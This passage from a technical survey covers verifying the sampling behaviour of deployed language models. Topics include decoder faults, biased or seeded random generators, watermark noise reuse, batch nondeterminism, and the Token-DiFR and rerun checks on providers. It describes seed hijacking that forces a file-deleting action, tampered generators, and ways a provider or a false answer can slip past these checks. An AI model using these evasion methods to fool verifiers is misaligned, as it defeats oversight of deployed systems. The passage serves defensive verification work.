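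Rare outputs are poor indicators for this purpose because even independent runs nearly always match on whether they occur. The assistant's first-turn action is more informative because independent runs match on it only 52% of the time.

The hidden condition may also last longer than a session, or depend on the account or the time of day. The tester can vary these one at a time, in random order, and use the largest group of runs that behave alike as the unit for counting. But no test can reveal a condition that stays the same throughout the testing. If a provider chose a configuration at random once a month, a week of testing would examine one configuration, however many sessions it included. A record of repeated runs also can't establish whether the provider drew a particular output honestly; that requires an audit of the run that produced it.

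### After an update

An estimate applies only to the system that produced the runs. If the provider changes the model, the decoder or the hidden instructions, the failure rate may change, and neither bound limits by how much.

Suppose the assistant passes 1,000 clean runs, and then an update raises its deletion rate to 1%. The next 100 runs will all be clean with probability 37%. If they are, a tester who pools all 1,100 runs would report an upper bound of 0.272%, less than a third of the true rate. The new runs alone give a bound of 2.95%, which is looser but correct. A sequential test has the same problem, so the tester must reset its score to 1 after an update.

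Earlier runs could still count if someone showed how much the update can change the outputs. For example, if no set of outputs gains more than 0.1 percentage points of probability, the old bound of 0.299% becomes 0.399%. Showing this from outputs alone would take another large test of the new system. Someone with access to both versions' token probabilities might be able to calculate it, but a customer often learns of an update only from the provider, if at all.

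## Biased samplers and weak random number generators

Even if the verifier's analysis is correct, a certified deletion rate can be wrong for the deployed assistant if the assistant doesn't sample tokens the way the analysis assumed. The decoder may use different token probabilities from those the verifier analysed, the random number generator may favour some values, or draws may depend on each other even though each has the right probabilities on its own.

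A wrong distribution and a biased generator can look identical from outside, because both change how often each token appears. Someone with access to the software can tell them apart by replacing the generator's output with a fixed list of numbers. If the decoder still picks the wrong tokens, the fault is in the decoder or its probabilities. Dependent draws don't change the frequencies, so they can be detected only by comparing draws with each other.

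### How small errors accumulate

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes:

d(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₜ |P(t) − Q(t)|

If the deployed assistant answers with probability 0.5999 and deletes with probability 0.0011, its distance from the analysed one is 0.0001.

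Suppose that after every possible prefix, the deployed next-token distribution is within e of the assumed one. The effect on a whole output follows from running the two decoders side by side:

1. Link their random draws so that they choose the same token as often as possible. Two distributions at distance e can be made to agree with probability 1 − e.
2. While the decoders agree, they have the same prefix, so their next distributions are again within e.
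3. After L tokens, the two outputs are therefore still identical with probability at least (1 − e)ᴸ.
4. An event can occur in one output and not in the other only if the outputs differ.

The probability of any event over L tokens therefore changes by at most

1 − (1 − e)ᴸ

which is never more than L × e. For e = 0.0001 and L = 1,000, this is about 9.5%.

| Error per token | 32 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
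|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.32% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains and show that it can't be improved. A decoder that inserts a forbidden token with probability e at every step reaches it exactly. They also show that if a fair coin decides which of two systems produces an output, the best possible guess of the system from that output is right with probability ½ plus half the distance. At a distance of 9.5%, that is 54.8%, so a single 1,000-token output reveals very little about whether the decoder is faulty.

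The assistant has no turn limit, so the formula above gives no useful bound. But a run can go wrong only on turns it takes, so the change is also at most e times the average number of turns, or 0.0001 × 1.664. The probability of eventual deletion therefore lies between about 0.150% and 0.183%, rather than being 0.166%. Both ends are attainable. For example, probabilities of 0.0011 for DELETE and 0.5999 for ANSWER give the upper end, 0.0011/0.601, or 0.183%.

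Threshold guarantees still hold under such an error if they have enough margin. If BEAVER had proved that a 32-token response is acceptable with probability at least 0.95, an error of 0.0001 per token would reduce the guaranteed probability to 0.947, which is still above a threshold of 0.9. A claim about every possible run has no such margin. For example, the assistant never deletes files with top-p at 0.99, but it would delete them in about 0.017% of runs if the decoder let DELETE through with probability 0.0001 per turn.

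If a sampler emits a forbidden token with probability 0.0001, 30,000 draws would reveal it with probability 95%. Detecting that ANSWER has probability 0.5999 instead of 0.6 would take nearly 200 million draws, so for errors of this kind it is better to compare the computed probabilities directly.

### Verifying a range of probabilities

A verifier who knows the token probabilities only approximately can use an interval Markov chain, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) uses a definition in which an adversary picks any probabilities that lie within the bounds and sum to one. With an error of up to 0.0001 in each of the assistant's probabilities, the intervals are 0.5999 to 0.6001 for ANSWER, 0.3989 to 0.3991 for RETRY and 0.0009 to 0.0011 for DELETE. *Parametric Verification* (2019) points out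 that each choice limits the others. For example, if DELETE takes its highest value and ANSWER its lowest, RETRY must be 0.3990.

The highest probability x of deletion satisfies

x = max over allowed probabilities of (P(DELETE) + P(RETRY) × x)

which again gives 0.183%, and a minimum in place of the maximum gives 0.150%. PRISM, the program whose notation LLMChecker uses, can do this calculation. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), users can write an interval such as [0.85, 0.95] wherever they would otherwise write a probability, and PRISM checks the property for every value inside it.

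The results are sound but often loose, because the intervals don't capture how errors are related. Suppose a model outputs "yes" with a fixed but unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and a program calls it twice. The sequence "yes, no" has probability p(1 − p), which is between 0.24 and 0.25. In a tree of prefixes, the two calls are different states with separate intervals, so the adversary can set p to 0.6 for the first call and 0.4 for the second. The computed range becomes 0.16 to 0.36. An uncertain temperature has the same effect, since it shifts all the probabilities together while the intervals allow each one to vary separately.

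*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes two readings of the intervals. They can describe one fixed chain whose exact probabilities are unknown, or an interval Markov decision process, in which an adversary can choose new values at every step. The second reading generally gives wider ranges, but it also covers errors that depend on a run's whole history.

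Intervals often come from data. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, derive guarantees for models learned from samples, covering all specifications in linear temporal logic. Suppose a tester records 1,000 turns of the assistant with 600 answers, 399 retries and one deletion. The 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.569 to 0.631 for ANSWER and 0.00003 to 0.0056 for DELETE, which give a range of 0.004% to 0.97% for the chance of eventual deletion. Most of this width comes from the data rather than the method, since counting one deletion directly in the same 601 completed runs gives an upper limit of 0.92%.

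If a transition's probability interval includes zero, the transition may also not exist. If ANSWER and DELETE could both have probability zero, the adversary could choose RETRY forever, and the proof that the assistant almost surely ends would fail.

### Two faults in a commercial decoder

An interval doesn't help if the deployed probabilities lie far outside it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two such faults in the service that runs its Claude models. In one, a misconfiguration gave high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault began on 25 August 2025 and lasted until 28 August for two models and until 2 September for a third.

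The other fault was in truncation, which requires the decoder to find the most probable tokens. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate routine for this. Its errors were supposed to affect only the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and configurations it sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models.

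Dropping a token that has probability q moves the distribution by a distance of q. For the assistant, dropping ANSWER, which has probability 0.6, moves the distribution by 0.6 and leaves RETRY with probability 0.9975 and DELETE with 0.0025. The damage depends on whether the fault affects single turns or whole runs.

| When ANSWER goes missing | Runs that end in DELETE |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.166% |
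| On 1% of turns, independently | 0.171% |
| On every turn of 1% of runs | 1.16% |

An affected run of the last kind can stop only through deletion. Some faults persist for a user across requests. For example, a separate routing bug described in the same postmortem sent some requests to the wrong servers, and follow-up requests were likely to reach the same wrong server.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic has since switched to an exact routine, added tests for unexpected characters and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Software can also detect the truncation bug without statistics, because the decoder must always keep the most probable token. It can check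 this at every step by comparing the kept tokens with the model's scores, as long as it finds the highest score by a separate, exact method.

A gate outside the model still blocks deletion if the sampler is biased or the random number generator is weak, but a guarantee based on truncation may fail. For example, if the decoder loses the ANSWER token and keeps adding tokens until their original probabilities total 0.99, it also adds DELETE.

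### Random bits that are almost fair

A correct decoder still produces wrong frequencies if its random numbers are biased. Suppose the decoder builds its number u from random bits. The interval for DELETE, from 0.999 to 1, consists almost exactly of the numbers whose first ten binary digits are all 1. Fair bits produce that pattern with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.098%. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.51, the pattern has probability 0.51¹⁰, or 0.119%. A bias of one percentage point per bit makes deletion 22% more likely, because a rare token depends on many bits and the bias compounds across them.

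A constant bias is easy to remove if the bits are independent. John von Neumann's method reads them in pairs, outputs 1 for "10" and 0 for "01", and discards the other pairs. If each bit is 1 with probability p, then "10" and "01" both have probability p(1 − p), so the output is fair whatever p is.

In the 1980s Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani defined a weaker kind of source, for which this repair fails. The probability of each bit can depend on all the earlier ones, as long as it stays within δ of one half:

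½ − δ ≤ P(next bit is 1 | all earlier bits) ≤ ½ + δ

The source behaves like an adversary in an interval Markov decision process. Let δ = 0.1 and suppose the source makes "10" as likely and "01" as unlikely as possible. It gives "10" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "01" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Von Neumann's method then outputs 1 with probability 0.36/0.52, or 69%, which is more biased than a raw bit's maximum of 60%. Santha and Vazirani proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a fairer bit from one such source than the source itself provides. With two independent sources, a program that outputs 1 when their bits differ and 0 when they match will output 1 with probability within 0.02 of one half.

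The sampler in the section on oracles uses groups of four fair bits to simulate a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3. If the bits come from a Santha-Vazirani source with δ = 0.1 instead, the probability of heads can be anywhere from 16.6% to 45.5%. The source still gives every finite pattern of bits a positive probability. A first bit of 0 is enough to select ANSWER and has probability at least 0.4, so the assistant still ends almost surely. Any claim proved for unrestricted choice also holds, because its proof doesn't depend on the probabilities.

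Counting the 1s in about 20,000 bits reveals a constant bias of one percentage point. A source that favours 1 after some sequences of bits and 0 after others can pass this test, so testers also look for patterns. No fixed set of tests can find every pattern, and patterns that depend on a secret are especially hard to find.

### Too few seeds, or seeds that others can guess

Even a well-designed generator can produce no more sequences than it has seeds. Suppose a program draws a 32-bit seed uniformly for each run and everything else is fixed. The output is then a function of the seed, so each prompt has at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible outputs. If k seeds lead to some event, its probability is k/2³², so every event probability is a multiple of 2⁻³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

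Using 32-bit seeds makes little difference to ordinary rates but a large difference to the probabilities of very rare events. If different seeds give effectively unrelated sequences, the assistant's deletion rate across all seeds will typically be within 0.0001 percentage points of 1/601. Nazeri and colleagues were analysing the ideal distribution when they found harmful responses with probability lower bounds near 10⁻³⁴. A system with 32-bit seeds either never produces a given response or produces it with probability at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A proof that no possible run of the ideal decoder is bad also holds for the seeded one, because the seeds can only select runs the ideal decoder allows. However, a bad run that refutes the claim for the ideal decoder may not refute it for the seeded one, because there may be no seed that produces that run.

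When there are finitely many equally likely seeds, a property that holds almost surely also holds for every seed. The assistant's longest series of retries over all 2³² seeds should be about 24 turns. A tester could confirm this by trying every seed, but at one run per second, a single prompt would take 136 years on one machine or five days on ten thousand.

Seeds often come from a small or predictable set. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed the generators in widely used machine-learning libraries, focusing mostly on training and privacy. Keras used the fixed text "global_seed" by default, its TensorFlow version picked a seed between one and a billion, and some functions in TensorFlow Privacy used the system time. If an attacker knows the time of seeding to within ten seconds and the clock counts microseconds, there are only about ten million seeds to try.

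A guessable seed need not affect how often each output appears, so frequency tests can still pass. But it undermines any claim that an opponent can't predict the output. A reviewer can find the fault in the source code by checking where the seed comes from and how many values it can take.

### Altered generators

Someone may also tamper with the generator on purpose. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image to certify statistically how much the image could change without changing the answer. By altering bits inside a standard generator, they made the certified amount up to 81 times too large. The formula was correct but assumed normally distributed noise, which the generator no longer supplied.

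The 81-fold error came from a crude change that made all the noise positive, which statistical tests easily detect. A subtler change inflated certificates by at most a factor of six. It passed a test for normally distributed noise at a threshold of 0.01, but its p-value of 0.045 would have failed at the more common threshold of 0.05. Standard tests of the raw bits reliably detected the change only on sequences longer than 100,000 bits, though the recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits.

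Three years later, Prabhu and colleagues found that none of the libraries they surveyed tested its generator with a standard set of statistical tests. Most libraries' tests mainly checked that the same seed gave the same numbers, a check that a consistently biased generator also passes. Their tool, RNGGuard, finds calls to insecure generators in PyTorch and replaces them at runtime. The overhead is moderate, but it becomes significant if the tool also tests the numbers as the program uses them.

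In text generation, whoever controls u can choose any token with nonzero probability. Setting u to 0.9995 makes the assistant delete files on its first turn, even though its token probabilities still match the analysis. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026), a preprint, reports an attack of this kind. When an attacker controls u, BEAVER's bounds and every other claim about probabilities fail. No value of u selects a token with probability zero, so claims secured by a grammar or by correct truncation still hold.

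A log of the token probabilities alone would look normal even when the sampler is biased. If the log also records the chosen tokens, an auditor can check whether tokens were chosen about as often as their probabilities predict. Tokens to which the model gave a probability near 0.001, for example, should be chosen about once in a thousand opportunities. This check would miss an attacker who intervenes only a few times.

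### Watermarks that repeat the noise

Some providers watermark their text with a hidden pattern that software can detect using a secret key. In a scheme Scott Aaronson described in 2022, the decoder uses Gumbel-max sampling but computes the noise from the key and the last few tokens instead of drawing it at random. If the key is random and the computation behaves like a random function, each token still has the right probability. If, in addition, no sequence of tokens used to compute the noise repeats within the text, a single output considered alone follows the ordinary sampling distribution.

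A second run with the same prompt and key produces the same text, because the noise depends on the key and the preceding tokens, which are the same in both runs. If a thousand users send the assistant the same prompt under the same key, its first action will be the same for all of them.

| | Independent draws | Same key and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deletions | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody's files deleted | 36.8% | 99.9% |
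| Everybody's files deleted | practically never | 0.1% |

Averages remain correct under this dependence, but calculations that multiply probabilities as if attempts were independent do not. Three independent attempts that each succeed with probability 0.6 give at least one success with probability 0.936, but three identical attempts give 0.6. A thousand clean runs on one prompt count as a single run. If the assistant returns to the same context after each RETRY, it can loop forever, as it does with a reused seed. Different prompts can also share noise. In many chat systems, every prompt ends with the same marker opening the model's turn. If the noise depended only on that marker and the key, the first token of every reply would use the same noise.

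A tester can look for reused watermark noise by sending one prompt many times in fresh sessions, and by sending different prompts with the same ending. Without watermarking, two of the assistant's first actions match 52% of the time, so a match rate near 100% is easy to see. Designers can reduce the reuse by drawing fresh noise whenever a context repeats, but the decoder must then store past contexts.

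Other watermarks change the distribution itself. One common type adds a bonus to the scores of a secretly chosen half of the vocabulary. If DELETE receives a bonus of 2 and the other two actions receive none, its weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the share of runs that end in deletion rises from 0.17% to 1.2%. A verifier has to include the bonus in the sampling distribution.

### Asking the model to choose at random

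Under some requirements, the model itself must make a random choice, such as picking which customer to audit. Even a perfect decoder and random number generator can't ensure that the choice follows the required probabilities, because they sample from the model's token probabilities, which may be far from the required ones.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers. The prompt said that each server should be equally likely, to avoid exploitation by an attacker. An attacker who always picks the least-inspected server succeeds with probability

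1 − (probability of inspecting that server)

which is 75% against a uniform patrol. Over 1,024 independent calls, the figure was 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The latter two inspected one of the servers about once in a thousand calls.

The token probabilities of the open models that Gu and colleagues examined were already biased. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Its base model, which lacks the later training that turns it into an assistant, gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, so the later training probably causes much of the bias. Raising the temperature brought the frequencies closer to uniform, but no temperature produced output that passed the statistical tests, and very high temperatures also produced answers in the wrong format.

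*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions with 1,000 independent calls each. Ten of the models failed on every distribution, and the other passed only one, a coin that should come up 1 with probability 0.7. Most of the other ten missed this target by about 0.3, the error of a model that always returns 1. The problem carries over to practical tasks. When asked to spread the correct answers of multiple-choice questions evenly over four positions, GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and 4.5% at A.

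A test with one prompt is weak evidence about how a model samples with other prompts. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language and heavily biased in another. Gu and colleagues changed the direction a model chose most often by listing the options in a different order. A tester therefore has to vary the wording, language and order, make many separate calls for each version and compare the counts with the target distribution. In the patrol test, a uniform choice would inspect each server about 256 times, but Gemini 3 Flash inspected one of them about 35 times. That server alone adds (35 − 256)²/256, or about 191, to the chi-square statistic, which would stay below 7.8 in 95% of tests of a uniform patrol.

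Asking a model for many values in one reply can bring their frequencies closer to the requested distribution, because the model generates each value with the earlier ones in its context. But this also makes the values depend on each other. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, the counts looked reasonable, but the sequence repeated every ten values, so an observer could predict the next one. Testers can detect such repetition by measuring the correlation between values at different distances in the sequence.

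Models are much better at using a random number than at inventing one. The Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters chose evenly among ten digits when the prompt included a uniform random number, but the bias returns when a model writes its own seed. Letting the model write code doesn't guarantee uniform results either. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's programs called Python's generator without a seed, and the results were far from uniform, apparently because the environment reset the generator to the same state for each run. Telling Gemini to seed from the current time helped when it followed the instruction.

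For the patrol, seeding from the time would still be unsafe. If the attacker knows the program and the time to within ten seconds, about fifteen observed choices would be enough to identify which of the ten million seeds was used and predict every later inspection. Ordinary code can avoid both problems by choosing the server with a cryptographically secure generator, seeded by the operating system, and telling the model which server to inspect. The guarantee of a 75% success rate for the attacker then depends on that code and on the model inspecting the server it was given.

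## Hidden seeds and serving conditions

Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed does not guarantee that a commercial service will return the same text for the same prompt, because the scores the model computes depend slightly on what else the server is doing. A verifier who reruns a prompt may therefore get different text even if the provider is honest, and a dishonest provider can blame a mismatch on the server.

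### How other users' requests change the scores

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Many models run in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, which can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Graphics processors (GPUs) usually keep running totals in a more precise format, where the discrepancies are much smaller but still occur.

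Each of a model's scores comes from many long sums. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides the sums according to the size of the batch. With a small batch, it may split one sum among several parts of the processor and then add the partial results. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

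In passages from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attribute nondeterminism to the varying load on the server, which changes the batch size. This affects other kinds of processor too. They reject an older explanation, that parallel parts of the processor finish in an unpredictable order, because a model's computation usually doesn't contain the kind of addition that would make this matter. In models that send each token through only a few parts of the network, other requests in the batch can also influence which parts a token uses (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025).

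A small change in the scores changes the chosen token only when the choice is close. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Shifting 0.001 from "eggs" to "butter" reverses their order, so greedy decoding picks "butter". Sampling with a fixed seed has the same weakness. If rounding lowers the assistant's probability of ANSWER from 0.600 to 0.599 and raises that of RETRY to match, any random number u between those values now selects RETRY, so one seed in a thousand gives a different first action.

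The switched token becomes part of the context, so it can change the rest of the text too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again in batches of varying size. In the 80 requests they plotted, the two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most outputs differed again almost immediately.

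### The Thinking Machines repair

Karvonen and colleagues report that He and Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs. The lab's fix is batch invariance, meaning the software adds up the numbers for each token in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this required new routines for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, the main steps that involve long sums. Repeated runs then produce identical outputs, as long as the model, software and type of processor stay the same.

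The new routines are slower because they don't adapt how they divide the work to the batch size. In Gond and colleagues' tests, the standard matrix multiplication peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant one at 194 trillion. Turning on the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 24% to 36%. These figures are for one version of SGLang and one model with 8 billion parameters, and better routines could reduce the slowdown.

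The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable outputs. When one of eleven requests in a batch required determinism, SGLang had to use the slower routines for all eleven.

### LLM-42: decode, verify and roll back

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this. It borrows its structure from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. LLM-42 uses the same model for both jobs:

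1. The server generates a group of tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs the model again over those tokens in a single pass of fixed size. Most GPU routines add in the same order whenever the input has the same size, so this pass gives the same result every time.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the first wrong token with the one from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
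4. It also replaces the stored intermediate results for the kept tokens, because small errors in them could affect later tokens.
5. It continues from there, and sends the user only checked tokens.

Each check produces at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. When the temperature is above zero, the sampler computes its Gumbel noise from the seed, so the same scores always lead to the same choice.

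| Eleven requests, one of which needs a repeatable output | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary routines, no guarantee | 931 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | about 415 |
| LLM-42 | 911 |

Larger checking passes make better use of the processor, but each disagreement discards more work. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46.4% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass. When all 4,096 requests in a test needed repeatable outputs, it regenerated 0.3% of the tokens for ordinary chats and 11% for prompts based on long scientific papers. In that setting, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

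Both methods make an honest provider's output repeatable on the same system. They don't show a customer which model the provider ran, because a different model served this way would be just as repeatable.

### Where the probabilities vary most

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the variation in token probabilities directly. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3-VL and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3) on three types of Nvidia GPU and Huawei's Ascend 910. In every configuration, they ran each of ten questions from a general-knowledge benchmark 50 times, alongside other questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They compared the probabilities only up to the first token on which any run differed, so that every comparison used the same context.

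For about 90% of the probabilities, the highest and lowest of the 50 values were less than 0.01% apart, but for about 1% the gap reached 5%. The gaps were usually small partly because the data included the ten most likely tokens at every position, most of which had probabilities near zero. The large gaps occurred for tokens with probabilities from about 0.1 or 0.2 up to 0.8 or 0.9. They were similar across models and processors and grew with the batch size.

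The raw scores varied by about the same amount for all tokens, so the pattern comes from softmax. If one token's score changes slightly and the others stay the same,

change in probability ≈ p(1 − p) × change in score

This is largest at p = 0.5. Suppose a token's score rises by 0.1:

| Probability before | Probability after | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.01 | 10% |
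| 0.5 | 0.525 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

Fu and colleagues describe variation in probabilities near zero as negligible. That is right for the text a user typically sees, but the relative change matters more for rare failures. A rise of 0.1 in the score for DELETE would make deletion about 10% more likely on that turn. If such changes go down as often as up, they largely cancel out over many runs, but a calculation from a single reading of the probabilities would include the error.

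The study covered only English prompts, one number format and models that fit on a single GPU. Splitting a model across several GPUs introduces more sums whose order can vary. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from one run could predict how sensitive an output is to this noise, which would make repeated runs unnecessary.

### Replaying a run with the same noise

Verifiers need a way to distinguish numerical noise from a wrong model or a faulty decoder. Providers also have reason to check, since when Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model with a reference version, some were only 61% to 72% similar to it in how the model used tools. A cryptographic proof of the exact computation would remove the ambiguity, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for Llama-2-7B.

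Their own method, Token-DiFR, requires a trusted copy of the model and the seed the provider used. It applies to Gumbel-max sampling, which picks the token with the highest total of score and noise. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole output through the trusted copy in one pass, recreates the noise at each position and finds the token that should have won. The disagreement at that position is

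(score + T × noise) for the verifier's token − (score + T × noise) for the provider's token

where T is the temperature. The result is zero if the tokens match. Because the verifier uses the provider's text as context throughout, one switched token doesn't make all the later ones look wrong.

Suppose the noise for the assistant's first turn is 0.3 for ANSWER, 0.7 for RETRY and 0.5 for DELETE. With log probabilities as scores and T = 1, the totals are −0.211, −0.219 and −6.408. ANSWER has the highest total, so it is the verifier's expected output. If the provider reports RETRY, the disagreement is 0.008, which rounding could explain, but reporting DELETE gives a disagreement of 6.197. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on matching hardware, about one token in 100,000 had a disagreement above 4.3, not counting tokens that the verifier's truncation had excluded.

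About four tokens in 10,000 from the honest Llama runs were outside the verifier's truncated list, which matters for proofs that rely on truncation. Numerical noise can move a token across the cut-off, so the same token may be possible on one server and impossible on another. Truncation can be relied on to remove a forbidden token only if that token is well below the cut-off.

### Detection rates and false alarms

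Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on A100 and H200 GPUs and deliberately introduced faults. Two of the faults saved computing resources, one by storing the model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, and the other by storing intermediate results with 8 bits. The others included a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The test averages the disagreement over a batch of tokens, because most tokens match even when something is wrong. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, since many positions have only one likely token.

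The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with honest runs from both types of GPU. The scores measure how well the test separates faulty from honest batches while raising false alarms on at most 1% of honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
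| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit intermediate results | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The abstract says 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999, but that score sets no limit on false alarms. When false alarms are limited to 1%, the score is 0.977. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high. If one batch in a thousand is faulty, a test that catches every faulty batch still raises about ten false alarms for each faulty batch it catches, so the verifier has to retest flagged providers on new tokens.

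When the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature error. A simpler test averages how improbable the provider's tokens are. It doesn't need the seed, and it detected the temperature error on mixed hardware. But it needed five to ten times as many samples to detect faults such as 4-bit weights, and a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

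The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one standard software library produced disagreements about as large as those from the 8-bit fault, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from their main set of honest runs.

In Activation-DiFR, the provider sends compressed copies of the model's internal values. This method can detect 4-bit weights from two to four tokens, but it doesn't check the sampler, so a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send matching values.

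Karvonen and colleagues didn't test either method with speculative decoding or with decoders that enforce a format. They propose extending Token-DiFR to speculative decoding by having the provider record whether each token was accepted from the draft, replaced or added at the end. The verifier would then need both the draft model and the target model.

### Rerunning a workflow

Agents often combine several model calls with searches and other tools, and two honest runs may produce differently worded results. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, proposes a check for such workflows that doesn't require matching text. The party that runs a step publishes digests, short codes that identify its input, output and context without revealing them. It also publishes a digest of the rule for comparing outputs. Anyone who doubts the result can run the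 step again k times and accept the claimed output y if

median of distance(y, y′₁), …, distance(y, y′ₖ) ≤ τ

Here y′₁ to y′ₖ are the new outputs and τ is the threshold. The distance comes from a program that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The median prevents one unusual rerun from deciding the result.

Alimoğlu tested the method on answers from Claude Sonnet 5 to questions that combine facts from several articles. A threshold of 0.608, tested on questions not used to set it, accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. In an earlier trial, two honest answers to one question came out 0.95 apart because the software had picked up settings from the machine it ran on.

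Most confident false answers to the right question passed. One reversed the order of two Civil War battles and was only 0.115 from a correct answer, because the distance mainly reflects a text's topic. The table shows how many claimed outputs each rule accepted.

| Claimed output | Fixed threshold, one rerun | Fixed threshold, five reruns | Threshold set for each case, five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
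| Honest answer | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Answer to another question | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| False answer to the right question | 26 of 29 | 27 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| False answer designed to pass the last rule | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

More reruns give a more accurate estimate of the median distance, but don't change its true value. Suppose a false answer is within the threshold distance of 90% of honest reruns. A test that uses one rerun accepts it 90% of the time, and a test that uses the median of five accepts it 99.1% of the time. Extra reruns help reject a false answer only if its true median distance is above the threshold.

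The rule in the last column sets the threshold one standard deviation above the average distance between honest reruns, so it is stricter when the honest answers are nearly identical. It still accepted about a third of the ordinary false answers, and with only three reruns it rejected 3 of 15 honest ones. Fifteen honest trials are also too few to rule out a false-rejection rate of nearly 20%.

Steps that use live data raise a separate problem, because replaying them does not verify the data. One step in Alimoğlu's workflow fetched a random number from a website. A rerun would fetch a different number, so the verifier supplies the recorded one instead. This checks that the rest of the step follows from the record, but the website may never have returned that number. Similarly, an agent might approve a payment because a bank reported a balance of £500. Replaying the decision with £500 shows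 that the approval was consistent with that balance, but the replay would succeed even if the agent's operator had invented the balance. To show that the bank really reported £500, the operator would need independent evidence, such as a record signed by the bank.

### Choosing among hidden draws

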